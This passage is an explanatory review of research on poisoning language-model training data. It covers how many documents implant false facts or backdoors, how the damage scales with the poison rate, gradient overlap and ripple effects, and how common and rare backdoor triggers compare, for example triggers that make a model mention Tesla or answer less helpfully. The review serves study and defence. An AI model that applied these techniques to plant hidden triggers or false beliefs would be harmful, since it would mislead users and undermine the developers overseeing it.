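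The researchers also tried to repair individual answers using activation patching. They copied the numbers that a clean model had calculated for the last token of the prompt into the same layer of the poisoned model, then let the poisoned model finish the calculation. This restored the preference for the true answer in up to 56.8% of cases. It worked best in layers 29 to 36 of the 3-billion-weight model and layers 19 to 24 of the smallest model, and less well on questions where the poisoned model preferred the false answer more strongly.

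Patching is only weak evidence about where a model stores a fact. By the last few layers, the clean model has nearly computed its answer, so copying its activations from those layers also copies much of the answer. Churina and colleagues partly accept this limitation. They treat the result as evidence that the late layers help express the false answer, but don't conclude that these layers are its only cause.

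### How many documents does one false fact need?

AI safety researchers sometimes plant a false fact in a model on purpose, for example to make it behave during a test as if it were not being tested. They do this by training the model on many invented documents that present the fact as true. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) measured how many documents this takes, mainly with Llama 3.3 70B, an assistant model with 70 billion weights. They planted one fact at a time, using 500, 2,000, 10,000 or 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each.

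The model typically began to answer as if a false fact were true after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or 1 to 5 million tokens. After 10,000 documents, it gave the false answer to most open-ended questions about the more plausible false facts, such as a golfer's refusal to join a rival tour. False facts that contradict basic knowledge, such as a law of gravity based on the cube of the distance instead of the square, needed more documents. Across 24 false facts, the probability that the model assigned to the false version before this training explained around 60% of the variation in how well the training worked.

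Slocum and colleagues reduced the number of different documents while keeping the number of training steps fixed, so the model saw each document more often. The model learned plausible facts about as well as before, but it learned implausible ones less well. For one implausible fact, the rate of false answers to open questions fell from 80% to 50% when they used 2,000 different documents instead of 40,000.

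The apparent authority of a document also mattered little. Slocum and colleagues got nearly the same results when they rewrote the documents to cite well-known institutions, invented ones or none at all. Documents worked better when they stated the false fact directly and were consistent with one another.

These amounts are much larger than the 20,000 tokens per fact after which Churina and colleagues saw their first shift, although neither set of documents included true statements about the facts. But the two tests were very different. Churina and colleagues recorded which of two short answers had the higher probability in small models trained only on the chosen facts. Slocum and colleagues planted whole stories with supporting details, mixed them with ordinary web pages, and judged what the model wrote.

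### Why extra documents add less and less

More recently, Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, also varied the number of documents per false fact, but they measured something else. They wanted a single model that would accept any fact placed between special markers in its prompt. They trained Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion weights, on documents about 40 false facts. Each document followed a prompt that stated its fact between the markers.

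Sutradhar and Roger then tested the model on 80 other false facts that had not appeared in training. They stated each fact in the prompt and collected eight responses. Another language model judged whether each response treated the fact as true and whether it named the prompt as the source. Their stricter measure, the belief rate, counts only responses that treated the fact as true without naming the source.

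| Training documents per fact | Belief rate (used the fact without citing the prompt) | Treated the fact as true, with or without citing the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.08 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.21 | 0.44 |
| 10 | 0.21 | 0.46 |
| 100 | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| 500 | 0.32 | 0.57 |

The paper's text gives 0.08 as the belief rate with one document per fact, but in its table 0.08 is the original model's rate. The rate with one document was 0.21, so the first document for each of the 40 facts accounts for more than half of the total increase from 0.08 to 0.32.

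Sutradhar and Roger found no useful gain beyond 100 documents per fact. The last increase, from 0.28 to 0.32, could be chance, since each rate comes from only 640 responses and the eight responses about the same fact are likely to be similar. They don't explain why the rate levelled off, but the model was probably learning a general habit of treating whatever stood between the markers as true. A five-hundredth document about the same fact would add little to that habit, while a document about a new fact would give the model a new example of it.

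Another set of runs supports this explanation. Sutradhar and Roger kept the number of documents at 100 per fact and increased the number of facts. On simple questions about facts that were new to the model, the belief rate rose from 0.09 before training to 0.65 with 100 training facts and 0.86 with 10,000.

When a model trains on the false fact itself, returns diminish for another reason. If the model gives the false answer a probability *p*, a small increase in that answer's score lowers the loss at a rate of 1 − *p*. This rate is 0.99 when *p* is 1% but only 0.1 when *p* is 90%, so each additional document has less effect once the model has largely learned the false answer.

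### What a threshold means when the effect is gradual

The gibberish backdoor has a fairly clear threshold, between 100 and 250 documents, but the threshold for false facts depends on which effect researchers count.

Alber and colleagues' figure of 0.001% is the lowest rate at which they could distinguish the poisoned model from a clean one, given the number of passages they reviewed. Detecting an effect half as large takes about four times as many passages. A larger review might therefore find harm at a lower rate, so the result is not evidence that smaller amounts are safe.

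Each question has its own threshold, the point at which the false answer becomes more probable than the true one. Suppose the true answer leads by 3 in log-probability on one question and by 6 on another, and every 10,000 tokens of false text reduce each lead by 1. The answer to the first question changes after 30,000 tokens and the answer to the second after 60,000. Across many questions, the share of changed answers therefore rises gradually with the amount of false text.

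The amount of false text needed depends on what rate of false answers counts as too high. In Churina and colleagues' experiment, false answers became the majority when the share of false statements was somewhere between 50% and 90%. For medical advice, one wrong answer in 20 might already be too many, and the models gave at least that many false answers when 10% of the statements were false.

The threshold also depends on how the question is asked. After Slocum and colleagues trained a model on the false law of gravity, it used that law to solve physics problems. But when they showed the same model a text that stated the law and asked what was wrong with the text, the model could identify the law as false.

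## How does random or low-quality text affect a model as a whole?

Random text does little general damage relative to its quantity. When a fifth of the training text was meaningless, a small language model's average loss rose by only about 1%. Readable but shallow text did more harm in a study that further trained finished models almost entirely on such text. Random or shallow text doesn't support any particular wrong answer, so its effect depends more on how far it shifts weights that the model also uses for ordinary text than on the balance of true and false statements.

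### Wrong labels in image classifiers

Early evidence came from image classifiers trained with many random labels. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) kept a fixed set of correctly labelled pictures and added more with random labels. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, a network still recognised 91% of new digits after training on 100 random labels for every correct one. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, accuracy was 85% with ten random labels for every correct one.

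The random labels did so little harm because they were spread evenly over the classes. Among 101 labels for pictures of a seven, about 11 are "seven" (the correct one and ten that are right by chance), while each other digit appears about ten times. The right answer is still the most common, so a network that learns these proportions ranks it first. When the researchers made one wrong label more common than the others, accuracy stayed high until that label was almost as common as the right one. A false claim repeated in many documents is like that more common wrong label, because all the documents give the same wrong answer.

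*Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* (Priebe, Huang and colleagues, 2022) proves that certain classifiers can still reach the best possible accuracy if the errors are spread evenly and the share of wrong labels is below (*K* − 1)/*K*, where *K* is the number of classes. For ten digits the limit is 90%, and about 89% of the labels in the MNIST experiment were wrong. The proof assumes unlimited data. In practice, a network needs more correct labels as noise increases. To reach 90% accuracy on MNIST, Rolnick and colleagues needed about 2,000 correct labels when there were ten random labels for each correct one, and 10,000 when there were fifty.

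They also added pictures made of random pixels to CIFAR-10, again with random labels. These barely affected accuracy however many they added, probably because they looked nothing like the test photographs. Gibberish in a text collection likewise rarely resembles anything a user would write.

### Random tokens in pretraining

In *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data*, Ru, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained the 124-million-weight version of GPT-2, an early language model, from scratch on 8 billion tokens of web text to which they had added random tokens to imitate badly decoded pages. The loss on clean text rose by 0.2% with 5% noise and by about 1% with 20% noise. If the clean model's loss is about 3, which is typical for this size, perplexity rose by about 0.6% and 3% respectively.

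Part of this small rise occurred because all the models trained for the same number of steps, so the ones with noise saw less clean text. When the researchers compared models after equal amounts of clean text, the gap shrank.

They attribute the rest to how little gibberish and ordinary text overlap. A model can learn to predict random tokens after random tokens without changing what it predicts after an English sentence. They suggest that the same separation lets one model learn several languages, although each is noise relative to the others.

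### How the damage grows with the poison rate

Halder and colleagues measured this relationship in more detail. They trained models of five sizes, from 135 million to 1.29 billion weights, in the style of OLMo, an open family of language models. The smallest trained on 8.7 billion tokens and the largest on 39.9 billion. They compared each poisoned model with its matched control at the same point in training.

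The researchers used two types of poison, both written as exchanges between a user and an assistant. The user's message contained an unusual punctuation mark ten times in a row. The assistant replied with random characters in one type and with a French translation of the opening of an English document in the other. These passages were easy to tell apart from ordinary web pages, which may have limited the damage. The punctuation could also have become the trigger for a backdoor. The researchers tested the models on both clean and poisoned text, but their power law describes only the results on clean text, where the trigger never appeared.

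The relative rise in perplexity, Δ, approximately followed a power law:

Δ ≈ *C* *ε*^*a*,

where *ε* is the poison rate. The constant *C* sets the overall size of the damage, and the exponent *a* determines how quickly it grows with the rate. The table shows what different exponents would mean.

| Exponent *a* | Damage when the rate rises from 0.1% to 1% | Damage removed by cutting the rate from 1% to 0.1% |
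|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 times as much | 99% |
| 1 | 10 times as much | 90% |
| 0.5 | about 3 times as much | 68% |

A low exponent is bad news for anyone cleaning a dataset, because removing nine-tenths of the poison leaves much of the damage in place.

The fitted exponent *a* started near 1 early in training, then fell towards 0 in the smaller models and rose above 1 in the larger ones. At the end of the planned training, both *a* and *C* were higher in larger models. In the power law, a higher *C* means more damage at high poison rates, while a higher *a* means that the damage shrinks faster as the rate falls. Poisoning could therefore damage a larger model more than a smaller one at high rates, but less at low rates. The comparison is imperfect because the largest model was trained on about twice as many tokens as the paper's formula prescribes for its size.

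Ru and colleagues' results roughly fit the same pattern. When the noise rate rose fourfold, from 5% to 20%, the damage rose about fivefold, which corresponds to an exponent of about 1.2. Because this estimate is based on only two rounded figures, the exponent could be anywhere from about 0.9 to 1.4.

### Why a smooth model suffers damage that grows with the square of the rate

A simple argument says that the exponent should be 2. Suppose a model has already reached the weights *θ*₀ that give the lowest possible loss on clean text. Training on a mixture with poison rate *ε* minimises

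(1 − *ε*) × clean loss + *ε* × poison loss.

The clean loss is flat at *θ*₀, so a tiny change in the weights barely affects it. The poison loss usually isn't flat there, and its slope, weighted by *ε*, moves the weights away from *θ*₀. As they move, the clean loss rises more steeply, and the weights settle where its slope cancels the weighted slope of the poison loss. The distance they move is proportional to *ε*. Near its minimum, the clean loss rises with the square of that distance, so the damage is proportional to *ε*².

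In a model with a single weight *w*, clean loss *w*²/2 and poison loss (*w* − 1)²/2, the damage grows exactly with the square of the poison rate *ε*. The clean loss is lowest at *w* = 0 and the poison loss at *w* = 1. The loss on the mixture is lowest at *w* = *ε*, where poisoning has raised the clean loss from 0 to *ε*²/2. That increase is 0.0000005 at a poison rate of 0.1% and 0.00005, or 100 times as much, at 1%.

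Halder and colleagues proved the general version. Their proof requires a loss that can be written as a power series near *θ*₀, a clean minimum that curves upwards in every direction, and a model that starts at that minimum. Under these conditions, the damage can contain only whole-number powers of *ε*, beginning with the square. If a fractional exponent holds down to very small rates, at least one of the conditions must therefore fail.

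Real language models rarely meet the last condition, because developers stop training before the loss reaches its minimum. The clean loss then still has a slope, so moving the weights a distance proportional to *ε* changes the loss by an amount proportional to *ε*, which is an exponent of 1.

Missing clean text also gives an exponent of 1. Subramanyam, Chen and Grossman (2025), in *Scaling Laws Revisited*, trained models on translation and web text at seven levels of corruption, and described the results with the formula

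loss = *A*/*N*^*α* + *B*/(*D*^*β* *Q*^*γ*) + *E*.

Here *N* is the number of weights, *D* the number of training tokens and *Q* the share of the data that is uncorrupted, so *Q* = 1 − *ε*. The other letters are constants fitted to experiments. In this formula, corruption has the same effect as a smaller dataset. For small *ε*, 1/*Q*^*γ* is about 1 + *γε*, so ten times as much corruption does about ten times as much damage.

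Without *Q*, the same formula gives a rough estimate of how much missing text raises perplexity. Halder and colleagues planned to train their model with 388 million weights on 12.8 billion tokens. With constants from an earlier study of clean training (*B* = 410.7 and *β* = 0.28), removing 1% of a dataset that size raises perplexity by about 0.17%. Since they kept the total number of tokens fixed, adding poison meant using less clean text, which should do some damage in proportion to the poison rate even if the poison itself did nothing.

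Corrupted examples can also be worse than missing ones. For a classifier with two classes, Subramanyam and colleagues use a standard result that if a share *η* of the labels is wrong, *D* examples are equivalent to about *D*(1 − 2*η*)² clean ones. If 10% of the labels are wrong, the dataset is equivalent to a clean one 64% of its size. Deleting the mislabelled examples would leave a clean dataset 90% of the original size, but the developer would have to know which examples to delete.

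### How rare examples can lower the exponent

To get a fractional exponent, Halder and colleagues studied data in which much of the useful signal comes from a few extreme examples. In their model, an example's size *U* has a heavy-tailed distribution, in which the chance that *U* exceeds *t* is *t*^−*q*. With *q* = 2, one example in 100 is larger than 10 and one in 10,000 is larger than 100.

Suppose the training procedure caps the influence of any example at *τ*. Raising the cap preserves more signal from the most influential clean examples but also lets each poisoned example have more influence. In this mathematical model, the poison always shifts the answer in the same direction by an amount proportional to *τ*, so it resembles a deliberate attack more than random text.

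If every weight gets plenty of data, the error from discarded signal is proportional to *τ*^−(*q*−1), and the error from poison to *ετ*. With *q* = 2, these are 1/*τ* and *ετ*, ignoring constants. They balance at *τ* = 1/√*ε*, where each equals √*ε*. The damage is the square of their sum, so it is proportional to *ε*, with an exponent of 1. The best cap *τ* is about 10 at a poison rate of 1% and about 100 at 0.01%. The damage at the lower rate is 100 times smaller, but under the square law it would be 10,000 times smaller.

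The result changes if each weight gets only a few examples, because one poisoned example can then overwhelm the clean ones. The poison causes an error of about *τ*² in each of a small share of the weights, proportional to *ε*, and none in the rest. The total damage is then roughly *τ*^−*q* + *ετ*². With *q* = 2, the two terms are equal at *τ* = *ε*^−1/4, and the damage is proportional to √*ε*, which gives the exponent of 0.5 in the table above.

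Halder and colleagues proved that, in this simplified model, the exponent for general *q* is 2 − 2/*q* with plentiful data and *q*/(*q* + 2) with scarce data. In simulations with *q* between 1.5 and 4, the measured exponents matched both formulas. With *q* fixed at 2, the exponent fell from 1 to 0.5 as the researchers reduced the amount of data per weight.

### Does this explain the results in language models?

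The idea that the simplified model also describes real language models is a hypothesis. Training changes the weights faster in directions where the loss curves more steeply. A direction with curvature *λ* takes a training time of about 1/*λ* to learn. Stopping at time *T* therefore leaves out directions for which 1/*λ* is much larger than *T*, just as a cap leaves out the signal from very large examples. If 1/*λ* is heavy-tailed, longer training recovers more of the clean signal but also gives the poison more influence.

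Halder and colleagues looked for this heavy tail in one model with 168 million weights, trained on 3 billion tokens. As far as they could measure, the number of nearly flat directions followed a power law with an exponent of about 0.3. If the quantities they didn't measure take the neutral values they suggest, their formula gives *a* ≈ 1.13. They present the whole account as a plausible mechanism and say several of its assumptions lack experimental support.

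An exponent between 1 and 2 also has a simpler explanation. At any fixed point in training, their formula for the damage is a sum of terms in *ε* and *ε*². If Δ = *ε* + 20*ε*², for example, raising the poison rate from 1% to 10% raises Δ from 0.012 to 0.30, a factor of 25. A power law drawn through those two points has an exponent of 1.4, although the formula contains no fractional powers. In their derivation, the fractional exponent appears only if the training time grows in a particular way as the poison rate falls. They assumed, but did not test, that their models were near this point in training.

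The exponent's fall towards 0 in the smaller models is harder to explain. If both terms add to the damage, their sum can't grow more slowly than *ε*. The derivation reaches an exponent of 0 by comparing models with different poison rates after different lengths of training, while the experiments compared them at the same point in training. Chance differences between training runs could also flatten the curve, because they don't shrink when there is less poison. Repeating each poison rate with several random seeds would help distinguish these explanations.

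### Junk that people can read

Most bad text on the web is not random. Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, tested whether popular, shallow posts from Twitter/X make a model worse. They took four finished assistant models, with 0.5 to 8 billion weights, and continued pretraining them on about 1.2 million tokens of posts. They then trained each model on 5,000 instruction-following examples so that it could still act as an assistant.

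The researchers defined junk in two ways. The first definition covered posts of fewer than 30 tokens with more than 500 likes, reposts, replies and quotes combined. The control text was posts of more than 100 tokens with no likes, reposts, replies or quotes. For the second definition, another language model sorted posts by quality, marking down clickbait and exaggerated claims. Its labels matched those of human readers 76% of the time.

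The table gives results for Llama 3 8B. In the reasoning test, the model answers difficult school science questions after writing out its reasoning. The long-text test measures how well the model finds and combines information in long documents.

| Share of junk | Reasoning, short popular posts | Reasoning, posts rated low quality | Long texts, short popular posts | Long texts, posts rated low quality |
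|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (control) | 72.1 | 76.6 | 89.7 | 93.8 |
| 20% | 71.2 | 77.6 | 89.7 | 93.4 |
| 50% | 69.3 | 77.3 | 80.0 | 93.0 |
| 80% | 64.1 | 77.6 | 79.0 | 92.9 |
| 100% | 57.2 | 67.7 | 71.0 | 86.2 |

Before this training, the model scored 77.2 on reasoning and 93.9 on long texts. Training on short popular posts lowered its reasoning score by 20 points, but training on the control text also lowered it by about five.

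The effect of junk depended heavily on how junk was defined. Posts rated low quality did harm on these two tests when they made up all of the text, but almost none when 20% of it was better posts. Short popular posts did harm when they made up 50% of the text, but very little at 20%.

The length of the posts makes the first comparison hard to interpret. Training on very short texts may teach a model to write less, which would hurt it on questions that need several steps. The most common new error was cutting the reasoning short or skipping it. Junk lowered the model's score by 14.9 points when it wrote out its reasoning, but by only 4.6 points when it answered the same questions without doing so. Length is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Xing and colleagues found that a post's popularity was a better overall indicator of the harm than its length. They also found that further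 training on clean text and instructions restored only part of the lost performance.

These losses are much larger than those from random tokens, but the experiments differ in more than the type of text. The posts were almost the last thing the models trained on, with no ordinary web pages mixed in. They were also ordinary English, so patterns learned from them could affect answers to users' questions more easily than patterns learned from random tokens. Neither result shows what the same posts would do mixed into trillions of tokens of pretraining text.

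### What an average score can hide

Backdoor experiments use much lower poison rates than these. The 250 documents that planted a gibberish backdoor made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. *Persistent Pre-training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024) reports that at a rate of 0.1%, three of four attacks had a measurable effect after post-training, and that a simple attack meant to make the model useless needed only 0.001%. Ru and colleagues tested no rate of random noise below 1%.

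At the poison rates used for backdoors, general damage would be too small to notice. Extrapolating from a perplexity rise of 0.6% at a poison rate of 5%, the rise at 0.00016% would be about 0.00002% with an exponent of 1, or about 0.003% with an exponent of 0.5. That rate is far below the tested range, and Halder and colleagues warn that the exponent may change at very low rates. But a backdoor doesn't need to cause general damage, since clean test text doesn't contain its trigger.

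A serious error on a rare subject can also have little effect on the average loss. Suppose poisoning lowers the probability of the right token from 90% to 1% at one token in every 100,000. The loss at those tokens rises by 4.5, but the average loss rises by only 0.000045 and perplexity by less than 0.005%. Halder and colleagues tested their models on about 1.6 million tokens at a time, so each test would include about 16 affected tokens.

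A large fall in a model's average score doesn't show which abilities the model has lost. Llama's overall score on a test with long texts fell from 89.7 to 71.0 when short popular posts replaced all of the control text. On one part of the test, where the model must follow a value as it passes from one variable to another, the score fell from 86.3 to 22.4. On another, where it must find the most frequent words in a text, the score fell only from 83.5 to 81.8.

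A model with a better average loss can still do worse on a particular task. Ru and colleagues trained one model on data with 5% noise drawn mostly from a narrow range of tokens, and another on data with 5% evenly spread noise. The first model predicted clean text better, but linear classifiers that used its internal activations to classify texts averaged 69.8% accuracy, against 71.1% for the second. The difference disappeared when they replaced the linear classifier with a small neural network, so the narrower noise had probably made the useful information harder to extract without removing it.

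## Why does corruption stay with some questions and spare others?

Training on a false statement changes a model's answer to a question when it changes weights the answer depends on and little other text reverses the change. Most questions have almost nothing in common with any given false statement, and ordinary text tends to correct the side effects that do occur.

### How one training step affects another question

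Suppose a model trains on the statement "The capital of Spain is Beijing". The training step moves the weights slightly in the direction that makes "Beijing" more probable. Other answers depend on the same weights, so they can change too. To a first approximation,

change in log p(*a*′ | *q*′) ≈ *η* (*g*′ · *g*).

Here *q*′ is some other question, *a*′ is a possible answer to it, and p(*a*′ | *q*′) is the probability the model assigns to that answer. The learning rate *η* sets the size of the step. The gradient *g* is a list with one number for each weight, showing how fast the log-probability of "Beijing" rises as that weight increases. The gradient *g*′ is the corresponding list for *a*′. The dot product *g*′ · *g* multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the results.

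A training step lowers the loss, −log p, by adding *ηg* to the weights. A small change in the weights changes any log-probability by about the dot product of that change and the log-probability's gradient, which gives the formula *g*′ · *ηg*.

A model with only three weights might have the gradient *g* = (2, 1, 0) for the false statement. If the gradient for the true answer, Madrid, is (−2, 0, 1), its dot product with *g* is −4, and one step with a learning rate of 0.01 lowers the log-probability of "Madrid" by 0.04. If the gradient for an answer about the spleen is (0, 0, 3), its dot product with *g* is zero and that answer doesn't change.

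Large models can contain many directions that barely overlap. Two random directions in a space of a billion dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.00003, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no overlap. This figure only suggests why small overlaps are possible, because real gradients aren't random. They come from English sentences, which all share grammar and vocabulary.

Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, splits the same formula into three factors: the gap between the model's prediction and the answer in the training text, the similarity of the two inputs (measured by the overlap of their gradients), and a correction that keeps the probabilities adding up to one. The gap shrinks as the model learns a false statement, so each further repetition has less effect on other questions too.

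Ren demonstrated the effect on a classifier of handwritten digits. After one large training step on a picture of a four, the classifier also gave "4" a higher probability for a picture of a nine, which looks similar. Its prediction for a zero hardly changed. The pairs of digits that affected each other most stayed fairly stable over most of training, so the effects of single steps could add up. The confusion between similar digits faded near the end of training, probably because the training set also contained correctly labelled nines.

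The approximation ignores terms proportional to *η*², which are small for one step but can matter over a long run. It also describes plain gradient descent on one example, while developers train on batches with more elaborate update rules. In a language model, each token of an answer becomes part of the prompt for the next, so *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), a paper on models that refuse harmless requests, applies the formula only to the first token.

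### Does gradient overlap predict which facts change?

The closest tests come from model editing, which directly changes some of a model's weights to give it a new answer to one question. In *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?*, Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024) made edits such as changing Leonardo DiCaprio's citizenship to Syrian, then checked facts that should change as a result, such as the language he speaks. The more a related fact's gradient resembled the edited fact's, the more the related answer tended to change, with a correlation as high as 0.85.

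The overlap did not match the logical relations between statements. The edited models still answered "Syria" when asked to complete "Leonardo DiCaprio is not a citizen of", and the gradients of the original statement and its negation were very similar. In a bilingual Chinese-English model, the gradients for the same fact in the two languages hardly overlapped, and an edit in one language rarely changed the answer in the other. This may be why the false answers that Churina and colleagues planted in English carried over only partly to Russian.

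However, Qin and colleagues found no significant correlation for facts that should have stayed the same, which are the ones that matter for unintended damage. Baser, Yildiz and colleagues (2026), in *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos*, tested such facts on a larger scale. They collected 11,427 facts and, for each of three models, chose 1,000 pairs of an edited fact and another fact. Gradient similarity predicted the size of the change in the other fact only moderately, with rank correlations of 0.31 to 0.69 across models and editing methods. The similarity of the model's internal activations for the two facts predicted it better, with correlations of 0.70 to 0.92. Both ranges may be higher than for random pairs, because the researchers chose pairs that covered a wide range of effects.

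A calculation for a single layer shows why activations matter. Suppose the layer multiplies its input *k* by a matrix of weights *W*, and training pushes the output towards a false value *v*. With step size *γ*, one step changes *W* by *γ*(*v* − *Wk*)*k*ᵀ, where *k*ᵀ is *k* written as a row. For another question, with input *k*′, the output then changes by

*γ*(*v* − *Wk*)(*k* · *k*′).

The false statement affects the second question only to the extent that the two inputs overlap. The editing methods that Baser and colleagues tested change selected layers, so activations in those layers may predict the effects of an edit better than a gradient over the whole model. Poisoned training can change weights throughout the model, and none of these experiments measured it.

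The editing studies also found that editing one fact can damage others with no obvious connection to it. In an example from Baser and colleagues, an edit to a political fact changes an answer about music. *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024) reports that edits mainly affect facts with similar internal representations, but that 16.51% of unrelated facts were severely damaged. Facts that a person would consider unrelated may therefore overlap inside a model.

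### When true and false statements compete

Gradient overlap explains which questions a false statement can affect. Whether the model's answer changes also depends on the true statements that push the same weights in the opposite direction.

Consider an idealised model that repeats answers exactly as often as its training text does. If the text contains *F* false and *T* true statements about a question, the model answers falsely with probability

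*F* ÷ (*F* + *T*).

250 false statements make up 96% of the total when there are 10 true ones (250 ÷ 260) and 2.4% when there are 10,000 (250 ÷ 10,250). The last column of the table shows what happens if the amount of clean text grows tenfold and the attacker adds nothing.

| Target | True statements | False answers with 250 false statements | False answers after tenfold growth in clean text |
|---|---|---|---|
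| Trigger phrase absent from clean text | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| Obscure fact | 10 | 96% | 71% |
| Common fact | 10,000 | 2.4% | 0.25% |

Adding clean text doesn't affect the trigger, so only the number of poisoned documents matters. But true statements about a fact usually increase along with the rest of the text, so corrupting a fact depends on the share of statements about it that are false.

This is an explanation of the pattern, not a measured law. It is consistent with the backdoors that needed a nearly constant number of poisoned examples, and with the experiment in which Churina and colleagues varied the share of false statements about 52 facts. But it implies that a single poisoned document is enough to plant a new trigger, whereas 100 documents failed to plant the gibberish backdoor. A real model needs many small steps to learn anything, and the formula doesn't include their number.

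Ordinary text in the training data should also protect untargeted questions by correcting side effects. Churina and colleagues used none, and their poisoned models with 3 billion weights lost an average of 12 to 16 points on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning. They describe the loss in their truthful control as much milder, but report it as 0.15 to 0.17 late in training. If 0.15 means 15 points, the control lost as much as the poisoned models, and the narrow training, rather than the falsehoods, did the harm. The poisoned models with 7 billion weights lost more, 21 to 27 points, but there was no control of that size.

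### Common and uncommon triggers

If clean text counteracts poison only where the two overlap, a trigger made of everyday words should be harder to plant than a strange one. Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment in *POISONBENCH* that tests this, although they designed it for another purpose. They poisoned 3% of a preference-training dataset with examples in which the prompt contained a trigger and the preferred answer mentioned Tesla. The table shows how many percentage points more often the poisoned models mentioned Tesla after the trigger than clean models did.

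| Trigger | Llama 3 8B | Qwen1.5 14B |
|---|---|---|
| "SUDO" | 97 | 99 |
| "energy saving mode" | 94 | 100 |
| "take a nap" | 85 | 96 |
| "think" | 57 | 88 |
| A row of dots | 21 | 2 |
| "please" | 7 | 3 |
| "What do you think?" | 6 | 65 |
| ":)" | 5 | 48 |

Fu and colleagues conclude that triggers work best when they don't fit the surrounding conversation. This may be because clean text competes with poisoned text. Many ordinary prompts contain "please", and the better answers to them rarely mention Tesla, while "SUDO" hardly ever appears in such conversations. "Think" is common but worked fairly well, perhaps because few prompts contain it on its own in that position. Fu and colleagues did not report how often each trigger occurred in the clean data, so this explanation needs a direct test.

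They also tested how far a planted behaviour spreads to similar triggers. They trained models to prefer less helpful answers when the prompt gave the year as 2024 or 2025, and normal answers when it gave 2022 or 2023. Llama's helpfulness score was about 63 for the two clean years and 27 for the two poisoned ones. For years not in this training data, it was 63 for 2020 and 2021, 28 for 2026 and 32 for 2027. The model treated each new year like the nearest years in its training data, as expected if it represents nearby years similarly.

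### Is the damage confined to the planted behaviour?

A trigger can limit the damage to certain prompts, but the model's answers to those prompts may also change in ways the attacker didn't intend. Fu and colleagues tested for both effects by planting mentions of Tesla, Starbucks, Trump and immigration in 22 models, using "What do you think?" as the trigger. Without the trigger, 19 of the models mentioned these subjects about as often as clean models did, with an average difference of less than two percentage points.

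They then checked the quality of three models' answers to prompts that did contain the trigger. Another language model judged how often each model's answer was better than the preferred answer in the original dataset. The ranges in the table cover the four planted subjects.

| Model | Average rise in mentions (points) | More helpful, clean model | More helpful, poisoned | More harmless, clean model | More harmless, poisoned |
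|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 4 | 63% | 63–75% | 64% | 60–67% |
| Llama 3 8B | 43 | 71% | 49–56% | 56% | 41–54% |
| Qwen1.5 14B | 82 | 58% | 26–51% | 63% | 30–58% |

Phi-2 was largely unharmed, but the attack had barely worked on it. In the other two models, the poison affected more than whether answers mentioned the name. Fu and colleagues suggest that more successful attacks are less localised, though three models are too few to establish this. The Tesla attack on Llama also counts against it, because mentions rose by only 6 points, yet the share of answers judged more helpful fell from 71% to 56%.

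The poisoned examples all contain the trigger, so a training step on one of them can affect the model's answers to every other prompt that contains it. If the poisoned examples happen to reward worse answers, training on them can also lower the general quality of the answers to those prompts.

### Altered details about famous and obscure topics

Peng, Wu and Chen (2025), in *Swallowing the Poison Pills*, tested poisoning with false facts and no trigger. They collected articles on ten pairs of topics, each pair made up of a famous and an obscure member of the same field, such as the chip makers Nvidia and Lattice Semiconductor. They judged fame by Google searches and visits to Wikipedia pages. In each article they changed a single detail, such as a date, place or name, and kept the false version consistent. They then rewrote the articles in several ways and turned them into questions and answers.

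Peng and colleagues fine-tuned open models on up to 250 of these examples using LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. They asked each model repeatedly about the altered details and subtracted the error rate it had before fine-tuning. After 200 poisoned examples, Llama 3.1 8B's error rate had risen by 34.9 percentage points on famous topics and 53.6 points on obscure ones. The absolute gap is 18.7 points, and the paper's headline figure of 54.6% greater inaccuracy on obscure topics is a relative difference. They estimate that obscure topics need about 40% fewer poisoned examples for the same damage.

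Adding 49 or 99 parts of clean Wikipedia text to each part of poison did not change the pattern. Most of that text presumably contains nothing about the altered details, so it should offer little protection.

General performance changed little. The table gives scores for models poisoned on famous topics.

| Test | Llama 3.1 8B, before | Llama 3.1 8B, after 250 examples | Llama 3.1 70B, before | Llama 3.1 70B, after 250 examples |
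|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (57 subjects) | 68.3 | 67.1 | 81.8 | 80.2 |
| GPQA (hard science questions) | 30.3 | 29.3 | 46.4 | 45.8 |
| Mathematics | 50.8 | 50.3 | 67.6 | 66.2 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 79.6 | 78.5 | 87.5 | 86.3 |

A loss of 1.2 points on MMLU is about 170 questions, which is probably far more than the number that mention the altered details. Most of the loss may therefore come from the fine-tuning itself. Peng and colleagues did not test this, because they compared the fine-tuned models only with the original models, not with models fine-tuned in the same way on the true articles.

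The idealised model correctly predicts more errors on obscure topics, but it greatly underestimates the errors on famous ones. Pretraining probably included thousands of statements about Nvidia, so 200 false ones would have little effect if every statement had equal weight. But fine-tuning comes last, with no true statements afterwards to counteract the false ones, and recent statements evidently affect a language model more than old ones.

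#### Smaller and compressed models

Peng and colleagues argue that famous topics resist poisoning partly because a model stores often-repeated facts redundantly, in several sets of weights, so poison that corrupts one copy leaves others intact. They did not look for such copies, but reasoned that smaller models should have fewer. After 200 poisoned examples, the rise in errors on famous topics was 37.2% greater in models with 7 or 8 billion weights than in models with 70 or 72 billion. On obscure topics, it was 63.6% greater.

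Poisoning also did more damage to compressed models. To compress a model, developers remove some of its weights (pruning) or train a smaller model to imitate it (distillation). Poisoning raised errors 17.6% more in compressed models than in the originals on famous topics, and 25.5% more on obscure ones. On obscure topics, one compressed model with 8 billion weights needed about 30% fewer poisoned examples for the same damage. Compression reduces both a model's redundancy and its size, so this comparison can't separate their effects.

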